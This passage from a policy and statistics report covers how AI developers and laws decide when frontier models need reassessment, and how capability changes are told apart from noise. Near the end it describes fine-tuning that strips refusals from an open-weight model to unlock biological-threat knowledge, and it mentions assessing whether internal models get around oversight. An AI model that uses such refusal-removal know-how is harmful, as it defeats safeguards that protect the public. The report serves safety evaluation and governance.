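The word "unexpectedly" makes such a rule hard to apply, because staff can't know that an update is surprisingly capable until they measure it. A light test of every update would solve the problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires its automated tests for every covered deployment, but here staff would need the test result to know whether the framework covers the update. OpenAI says in its newer governance framework that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests at suitable points, which may include the release of an updated model or a sign that a model's risks have materially changed.

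OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before its release, the company also applies the framework to a checkpoint it chooses during development. Because elicitation keeps improving, staff keep up with new techniques and reassess their tests as needed, but OpenAI doesn't commit to retesting old models each time a new one appears.

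### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic's policy now sets deadlines for publishing risk analyses and lets staff decide when to run individual tests. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models and practices as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The latest full account could therefore be about seven months out of date just before a new report appears.

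Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026. Before then, staff sometimes had to work very recent changes into a report at short notice. The company expected the coverage date to make thorough reports easier to produce.

Two kinds of event call for a separate analysis between Risk Reports. One is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Anthropic can publish this analysis in the model's system card.

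The other concerns models that only Anthropic's staff use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. Staff may have been using the model for some time by then. If they start on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 20 April, the analysis is due by 20 May, 80 days after the model went into use.

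In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also explain how it decided to use such models internally and whether those decisions still seem reasonable given what it has learned since. This review gives the company a reason to keep good records, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake.

### Four changes under the three rules

The changes below are invented, and the entries follow from the wording of the companies' documents.

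| Change | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine update adds 2 points on general benchmarks | Change assessment, but probably no full assessment | Covered only if it could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Wait for the next Risk Report |
| The developer distils a small public model from one below every threshold | Possibly a change assessment | Ordinarily no additional safety measures | Wait for the next Risk Report |
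| Customers gain the ability to fine-tune an existing model | No specific rule | Covered if the existing reports no longer apply | No specific rule; wait for the next Risk Report |
| A much stronger agent goes into use only inside the company | Assessment during development "as appropriate", with no fixed deadline | Covered if it substantially advances the frontier | Public analysis within 30 days of a finding that certain risks are significantly higher |

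OpenAI's rule is the clearest about changes in access, and Anthropic's is the only one of the three with a fixed public deadline for internal models. Google gives the most detail on how to compare successive versions. None of the companies says what score change on which test would count as "material" or "significant".

### How far below the threshold an alert must be

A developer that tests at intervals needs an alert threshold low enough to allow for what may happen before the next test. The size of the safety buffer depends on how fast scores are rising, how long the developer waits between tests, and how far a score may fall short of the model's true ability:

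buffer = growth per month × months between tests + test error

Suppose scores rise by 4 points a month, staff test every 3 months, and a score may be 5 points too low. The buffer between the alert threshold and the capability threshold has to be 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 points. If the capability threshold is 70, the alert threshold should be 53. A model that scores 52 does not set off the alert, though its true ability may be 57. Three months later it could be at 69, below the capability threshold.

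If growth doubles to 8 points a month, the buffer must be 8 × 3 + 5 = 29 points, which puts the alert threshold at 41. If a developer kept its threshold at 53, the model with a score of 52 and a true ability of 57 would pass 70 after about a month and a half without triggering the alert, and would reach 81 by the next test.

The developer could instead test more often. If scores grow by 8 points a month, testing every six weeks requires a buffer of 8 × 1.5 + 5 = 17 points, the same as before. Google's current framework still allows either response.

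The calculation so far leaves out the time staff need, once they have a result, to finish the tests and put safeguards in place. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment and the decision that followed. An extra month raises the buffer from 17 points to 21 at the slower rate of growth, and from 29 to 37 at the faster one.

The same formula is useful for checking an inventory's expiry dates. The sample entry for the invented model Example-4 had a 20-point buffer and lapsed after six months without a new test. With a test error of 5 points, that buffer is enough for six months only if scores rise by at most 2.5 points a month. If they rise by 4 points a month, the entry should lapse in less than four months.

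The weakest assumption here is that scores rise steadily. They often jump when a new model arrives, as they did on AISI's Zero Energy range, where no buffer would have given useful warning of Astra's success. A developer therefore has to test each major new model regardless of the schedule, and also test at regular intervals to catch improvements in tools and techniques between releases.

### What the law requires

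Legal duties to reassess a model often resemble the companies' own rules, partly because lawmakers borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed triggers for retesting. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, run light tests at points they choose and must also watch for signs that their last full assessment no longer holds. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. The cause could be a change in the model or in how people use it, a serious incident, or a discovery that the original tests were poor.

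If the developer changes the model deliberately, for instance through further post-training, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. This requirement applies only to changes that meet the "materially undermined" standard, and the developer is the first to judge whether they do.

The Code also says that signatories should update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI applies this by deciding every six months whether an update is necessary. It won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer". The Code defines such a model as one that compares well with a model the developer has already assessed, including on light benchmarks.

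The exception for an upcoming release makes sense for a company with limited staff, who would otherwise be writing about a model that will soon no longer be at the frontier. But customers may keep using the older model for a year or more while outsiders find better ways to use it. The six-month duty covers only a developer's most capable models, so after the new release, only the general duty to respond to material changes covers the older one.

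Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the amount of training computation at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

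With a clear figure, thousands of small companies don't have to wonder whether a minor adjustment has made them responsible for a frontier model. But the figure has the same fault as the old triggers based on effective compute, because low-compute fine-tuning that removes refusals or adds a dangerous skill would fall far below it. The figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a modification had changed a model significantly, but the company that made it would have had little warning.

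When the original developer modifies a model, the guidelines treat the result as part of the same model's life cycle. The developer therefore keeps its existing duties even if it calls the update a minor variant, but it doesn't have to start again as it would for a new model.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so post-training can bring a model within the law even if its pre-training run was below the limit. The limit does not account for improvements in algorithms.

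SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification to a model is substantial enough to require a new report. The law sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI's governance framework mentions further post-training and new integrations as possible reasons to update a report on a model covered by the EU's rules, but gives no figure for how large a change must be.

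The law also covers models that no customer has used. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The summaries go to the state, not the public, so they complement Anthropic's 30-day rule but don't replace it.

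New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. An incident may be the first sign that an old assessment was wrong, so the shorter deadline could also prompt an earlier review of the model. But the law still relies heavily on what each developer writes in its own framework.

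### Who decides what is material

One objection to these rules is that the developer decides whether they apply. Whether Google does a full assessment depends on what it "believes" about its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic's deadline for internal models starts only when Anthropic reaches a conclusion. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can make decisions without it. Each company also has a commercial reason to call an update minor, because a full assessment may delay a release.

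A team acting in good faith may expect an update to be harmless, choose a quick test, get an unremarkable score and stop there. Outsiders see only that no new assessment appeared, and they can't easily tell whether the staff looked carefully and found little change or hardly looked at all. If the rule is instead to test every three months, anyone who knows the test dates can see whether the company missed a deadline.

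Anthropic's experience supports relying on judgement. Its three-month rule led to more frequent but less thorough tests, and an inventory of recent but shallow results could be worse than one with fewer, better entries. Anthropic also found that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be far too cautious. Fixed numbers also miss some changes. A company that must test after a 4-fold rise need not test after a 3.9-fold rise, or when someone doubles a model's abilities with a better scaffold.

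The old numbers were also less objective than they looked. A developer had to choose the data, fit the curve and decide which earlier model to compare with, and a small change in the curve's slope could move a model across the threshold. Without access to a company's training records, outsiders could not have checked a claim that effective compute had risen only 3.2-fold.

Anthropic's argument is strong for full assessments, which can take specialists weeks. It has much less force for automated tests, which a developer can run on every update at modest cost. Even in 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed staff to start with a simple multiple-choice test and go further only if the results warranted it. There is a good case for requiring a fixed minimum of light testing and letting developers use their judgement to add more. Anthropic's policy from October 2024 until the 2026 rewrite worked roughly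 this way, since the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment even when the policy's numerical thresholds did not require one. The EU Code's six-month update has a similar purpose, though its exceptions weaken it.

Developers could also make their judgement easier to check without returning to effective compute. For each light test, a company could state in advance how far a model's score must rise above that of the last fully assessed version to trigger a full assessment, and report afterwards which updates reached that threshold. It would have to revise the thresholds as tests became too easy, and it might need to keep some of them from the public so that nobody could train a model to stay just below them. A regulator or outside reviewer could still see the unpublished thresholds.

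## Telling a real change in capability from noise

A developer that plans a full assessment after every 5-point rise in a light test needs to know how often chance alone would produce such a rise. A model's output is partly random, so the same version may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. The tasks are also a sample of those the developer could have set, and a different sample would have given a different score.

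### Comparing two versions on one test

Suppose an old version of a model passes 60% of 200 tasks and a new version passes 66%. The usual yardstick for such a gap is its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance would typically produce. If staff treat the two results as separate samples, the standard error is:

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200) ≈ 0.048

The standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so the 6-point rise is about 1.2 standard errors. Statisticians conventionally require 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a larger gap, up or down, only 5% of the time.

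But both versions attempted the same tasks, and this calculation ignores that. Many tasks were easy enough for both or too hard for both, and those tasks give no information about which version is better. A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which the results differ. Say 28 tasks went from fail to pass and 16 went from pass to fail. If the versions were equally capable, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the gap in standard errors would be:

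(28 − 16)/√(28 + 16) ≈ 1.8

The evidence for an improvement is now much stronger, though still short of the usual standard. This calculation requires the result of each task, so an outsider who has only the two percentages can't do it.

The number of tasks needed to detect a gap of this size depends on the gap, g, and on the share of tasks whose result changes, d:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²)/g²

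The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. Here g is 0.06 and d is 44/200, or 0.22, so the developer needs about 470 tasks. If it tested each version on a separate sample of tasks, it would need about 1,010 per version.

A developer can also choose a different trigger. The table below counts only rises, so the false-alarm rate at 1.96 is 2.5% instead of 5%.

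| Rise that triggers more testing (standard errors) | False alarms if nothing has changed | Real 6-point gains missed, 200 tasks | Real 6-point gains missed, 470 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 21% | 4% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 43% | 12% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 55% | 20% |
| 3.02 | 0.1% | 88% | 59% |

A developer with 200 tasks would miss a real 6-point gain more than half the time if it used the conventional threshold for statistical significance. "No significant change" in a system card may therefore mean only that the test was small. When a light test leads at most to a longer test, a change of one standard error may be the most sensible trigger. A false alarm takes up some weeks of specialists' time, but a missed change can leave a more dangerous model with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

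Repeating each task several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from the model's own randomness, though not the noise from the choice of tasks. Running the old version twice also helps, because it shows how many results change when the model hasn't. If 40 tasks change result between those two runs, 44 changes between the old and new versions are unremarkable. METR met this problem when it had models work on a speedrun, a contest to make a program finish sooner. According to The Decoder, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

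### Related tasks and many tests

These formulas assume that the tasks are unrelated, but test designers often write several tasks about the same program or laboratory method. A version that has learned one trick may improve on all of them. If tasks come in groups of m, and the changes in their results have a correlation of r within each group, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r.

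Suppose the 200 tasks consist of 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between tasks in the same group. The factor is then 2.2, so the test gives about as much information as 91 unrelated tasks. The paired result falls from 1.8 standard errors back to 1.2, and the developer needs roughly 1,040 tasks instead of 470. If staff overlooked the grouping and kept their trigger at 1.96 standard errors, their false-alarm rate would be about 9% instead of 2.5%.

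Developers also run many tests on each version. With 20 independent tests and a 2.5% chance of a false rise on each, the chance of at least one false rise is 40%. The standard correction is to raise the trigger to about 3.02 standard errors, which brings that overall chance back to 2.5%. But then even a test with 470 tasks would miss 59% of real 6-point gains.

A better approach is to keep the trigger at 1.96 and repeat any test that exceeds it, using a fresh set of 470 tasks. If staff count only the rises that appear both times, the chance of any false alarm across all 20 tests is about 1%, and they miss 36% of real gains. They need to write extra tasks only for the domains where the first result exceeds the trigger.

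### Leaked answers and changed software

Adding more tasks doesn't help when the answers to some of them have leaked into the training data. Suppose the new version was trained on the answers to 30 of the 200 tasks and now solves all 30, while the old version solved 18 of them. Those 12 extra tasks would raise the score by 6 percentage points even if the new version were no more capable. The rise would still look like improvement in a statistical test, which can rule out chance but can't detect memorized answers.

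Staff can check for a leak by comparing the versions on tasks written after the developer collected the training data. An improvement that appears only on the older tasks may come from a leak. But a small set of new tasks can't reliably show whether the improvement is real. With 40 tasks, a developer would detect a real 6-point gain only about one time in eight.

Changes to the test software can also raise or lower a score. A repaired tool, a longer time limit or a new scoring rule may turn dozens of failures into passes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence, found that OpenAI ran its capture-the-flag tests with one set-up for o3 and earlier models and a rebuilt one from GPT-5 onwards. Epoch AI therefore kept the two sets of results separate.

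Unclear version names can also make comparisons between models misleading. Some commentators argued that Claude Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that several of the scores they cited came from an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. On several of the other tests, both models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them.

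### Placing models and tests on one scale

Comparing two versions of a model can't show whether progress is speeding up. An analyst needs results from many models over several years to see that, but hardly any test lasts that long before every strong model passes it. Exam designers face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and they solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together.

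Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea for AI models, and Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, the formula gives 50%.

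In a hypothetical example, an easy test has a difficulty of 1 and a hard test has a difficulty of 3, both with α = 2. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A successor with a capability of 2.5 should score 95% and 27%. The same half-unit improvement adds 7 points on the easy test and 15 on the hard one. An analyst who looked only at the easy test might think progress was slowing down.

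A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test, provided other models link the tests they did take. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed both by reference to one benchmark. Epoch AI rescales the published index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

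The method assumes that a single number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images, while Gemini models did the opposite. A general index could therefore stay flat while a model became much better at one dangerous skill. The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much without adding any information. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models.

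Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method would detect a change of pace. They generated artificial scores in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, then fitted a line with one bend to them. With moderate noise, and if all models sped up together, the method detected the change within two or three months. It also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations in which none had occurred, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

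With a false-alarm rate that high, one alarm is only weak evidence of a real change. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method detects 90% of such changes, an alarm raises that chance to only about 21%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

The method can also miss real changes. On actual scores, it found a bend in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. This didn't count as a detection because the researchers had set their threshold at 2. Later data supported the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series and compared how well they predicted later models. On three of four measures, including the Capabilities Index, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the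 rest, did best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

Checking predictions against later data guards against choosing a curve merely because it fits the past, but the analyst has to wait for that data. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have accelerated as much, so a developer shouldn't assume the same trend in biology, for example.

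### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive scale than points on an index. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is almost the same as the one behind Epoch AI's index, but it uses human working time instead of difficulty. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time.

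METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on its updated figures, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend, particularly for the most capable models. *The Autonomous Frontier* puts Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The bottom of that interval is below GPT-5's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR tests models on largely the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more precise than comparing the separate intervals, but the width of an interval still matters for judging how far a model is from a fixed threshold.

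The interval is so wide because the test has few long tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a new model solves 80% of them. Its horizon is then longer than any task in the test, so the estimate depends on how the curve continues beyond the data. The horizon is about 80 hours if each doubling of task length lowers the number inside σ by 0.6, but nearly 180 hours if each doubling lowers it by 0.4. The test has no tasks long enough to show which is right, and adding some is slow and expensive because people have to spend weeks completing them.

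Another weak point is that METR averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that affects every model equally has little effect on the trend, but it fully affects a comparison between one model and a fixed threshold. Overestimating the horizon can cause a false alarm, and underestimating it can let a model cross the threshold unnoticed.

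These limits have become more serious as models have improved. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR now calculates its own combined index alongside the time horizon.

### How far ahead of trend Mythos was

Progress in AI cyber capabilities may have recently departed from its trend. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well models exploit known flaws, into a single index. It drew a straight line through the results since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

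An analyst calculates how many months a model is ahead of trend by dividing its distance above the trend line by the line's monthly rise. If an index rises by 2 points a month, a model 14 points above the line is seven months ahead. The result is sensitive to the slope, so with a rise of 2.5 points a month, the same model would be less than six months ahead. Even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview is three months ahead, so a real jump is much more likely than a lucky score.

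Evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret than evidence about exploiting them, because no good public test was still difficult enough for the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws with its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and made four false reports. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had already been good at it.

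A single model far above the trend line can't show whether progress has sped up or only jumped once. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and the next model, released four months later, scores 5 points higher than expected. That could reflect either a doubled pace or a single jump from a larger model. After another four months, a doubled pace would put the newest model 10 points above the old trend, while a single jump would leave it 5 points above. Analysts have to wait for that second model to tell the difference, but a developer that also waits may lose the time it needs to prepare safeguards.

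A single jump could plausibly explain part of the result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's general abilities, suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more training computation than the trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again, though perhaps not to its earlier pace. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model did not break the trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models did. The distinction matters less for cyber safeguards, because Anthropic had to deal with the model's abilities whether or not the next model would improve as fast.

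### The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures for the loss of its pre-trained models on unseen text from its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the four years before.

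The size of the change depends on how the analyst draws the lines. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times. Even the low figure would be a large acceleration. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) cautions that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and that the figures may not account for differences in how its models divide text into tokens. He still thinks it unlikely that the bend is only a flaw in the measurement.

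A more serious difficulty is that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a similar bend at that time. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December. Models differ both in their loss and in how well they use extra output tokens, and both indices let models use many tokens. Better use of tokens could have kept scores rising in the years when OpenAI's loss barely changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unpolished research note.

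Pre-training loss would have been a poor sign of the capability gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss figures for the two models differ little, although GPT-5.2 appeared nearly three years later and was far more capable. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so a developer that relied on it would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. However, loss is available as soon as pre-training ends, before anyone has built a scaffold or a set of hard tasks, so a sudden fall can prompt staff to prepare early.

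The cause of the bend is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects catching up and should flatten, whereas a faster pace caused by AI assistance with research would be more likely to last. Data from other companies could help distinguish these explanations. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and according to Techkoll, METR sees a faster fall in that curve in 2026 too, though a less distinct one. The two companies used different text, so analysts can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

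### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling of the pace of progress, which its policy defines as two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example of a developer whose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, because the two years' growth multiplies (9 × 9).

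The comparison period must cover at least three generations of models, so one unusually slow generation is less likely to make the pace of progress appear to have doubled. Anthropic also distinguishes a doubled pace from a doubling of its researchers' productivity, since doubling productivity may not double progress. In METR's *Notes*, the researcher Thomas Kwa argues that the productivity of individual Anthropic researchers has plausibly more than doubled, because the company reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Even if he is right, Anthropic could still be below its threshold.

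To apply the criterion, Anthropic needs a measure of its models' overall capability. Mowshowitz reports that it used its own version of Epoch AI's index in the Mythos Preview system card. A company can include private tests and unreleased models in such an index, which gives it more data than any outsider has. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its index rise faster than an independent one.

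The choice of models can determine whether the pace of progress appears to have doubled. In its assessment of Anthropic this autumn, METR estimated progress at 1.9 times the historical rate, which is close to a doubling. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that the data also fitted a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Under that interpretation, the pace had not doubled.

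Anthropic's criterion also requires that AI assistance could plausibly explain much of the doubling. A comment in late 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused Anthropic's speedup too, a year later. A trend line can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both causes would produce the same bend.

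Benzinga (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's August Risk Report, AI had made research inside the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR had already concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence was not public, including the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

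If Anthropic wrongly concluded that the pace had doubled, it would pay for very expensive security and might delay models for no benefit. Missing a real doubling would probably be worse, because the next generation would arrive sooner than Anthropic expected, leaving half as much time for every other safeguard. For this reason, Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

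### Independent trackers

Outside organisations can run the same tests on many companies' models and repeat them over time. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to do this. The platform tracks models from 15 developers in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a Risk Index that reflects both.

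Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that reasoning models scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. No single developer could have made this comparison from its own records. The report also found that the Risk Index stayed low for the GPT and Claude families, but rose and later fell in three of the four domains for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax. These results are now dated, but they show how a shared set of tests allows comparisons between developers, including those that publish little themselves.

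A combined index can fall when a model refuses more requests, even if its abilities have grown. The separate capability scores are therefore more useful for a capability inventory.

Concordia AI also reported that the highest Risk Index so far rose over the past year by 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control. A record never falls, and it tends to rise even when models don't improve, because each new model is another chance of a lucky score. If ten models are equally capable and chance typically shifts a score by 3 points, the highest of their scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Trackers can reduce this error by testing the record-holder again and using the second result.

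Small benchmarks add to the uncertainty. The top score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, rose from 25% to 40% in Concordia AI's data. If the platform used all 40, the number solved rose from 10 to 16, a change of about 1.5 standard errors when the two scores are treated as independent samples. Larger gains on two other cyber tests make it much more likely that the improvement is real.

AISI uses progressively harder evaluations and tests some models with the safeguards off. This gets closer to a model's full ability than testing only the public version, but the changing tests make it harder to read the results as a single trend. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects many other scores from developers' system cards, so its indices cover more models but reflect some of the developers' choices about software and scoring.

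Trackers that rely on public access can usually test a model only after its release, and refusals may lower its score, so they can miss a dangerous capability. They can also raise a false alarm when leaked test answers have inflated a score. They depend on the provider to keep serving the same model under the same name.

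## How fine-tuning changes capabilities and how the changes are found

Fine-tuning can also change a model while leaving its name nearly the same. An inventory entry describes one set of weights, but a popular model may soon have many variants that the developer hasn't tested.

### Who can test a fine-tune

A developer is best placed to test specialised versions of its own models, such as one for programmers, because it has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and all the training data. Its staff also do most of the testing. Outside evaluators can take part before release only if the developer gives them access.

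Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. A law firm, for example, might train a model on its contracts. The firm will mainly want to know whether the new version drafts better contracts, and has little reason to check whether it has also become better at hacking. The developer could check, but the frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't require a test of each customer's version. OpenAI's comes closest, because under it the decision to offer fine-tuning counts as a change that may need a new assessment.

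If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, train it further on their own computers and keep the result private, so that nobody else can test it. This doesn't require a large organisation. *Feyospace-v1* describes how an independent team of seven took existing open-weight models through a complete programme of cybersecurity training, including building the data and running the tests.

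Government institutes test some important open-weight models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models. That result applies only to Moonshot's own version, not to versions others have since made from it.

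### Abilities gained, unlocked and lost

Fine-tuning can give a model a new ability, make an existing one easier to reach, or weaken one.

Moonshot's K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. After much more post-training, one version of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 90.5%. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. A customer's fine-tune would involve far less training, so a gain this large is not typical.

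OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b already had some ability to answer questions about biological threats, but it scored zero on a set of them because it refused to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a version with extra biology training and no refusals scored above the human expert level of about 20%. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser.

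The clearest measurement of a lost ability comes from models of protein sequences rather than text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on viral proteins. In a model with 650 million parameters, this closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in the loss on viral proteins but raised the loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, which means the model became slightly worse at predicting them.

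When fine-tuning gives a model a new ability, the developer should raise the model's entry in the inventory. Removing refusals shouldn't change the entry if they based it on a copy that rarely refuses, although it does change what ordinary users can do. A lost ability is a weak reason to lower the entry for a published model, because somebody else may be able to train the ability back in.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

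Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained and tested the most harmful versions they could, to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They did this because developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a retrained version. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

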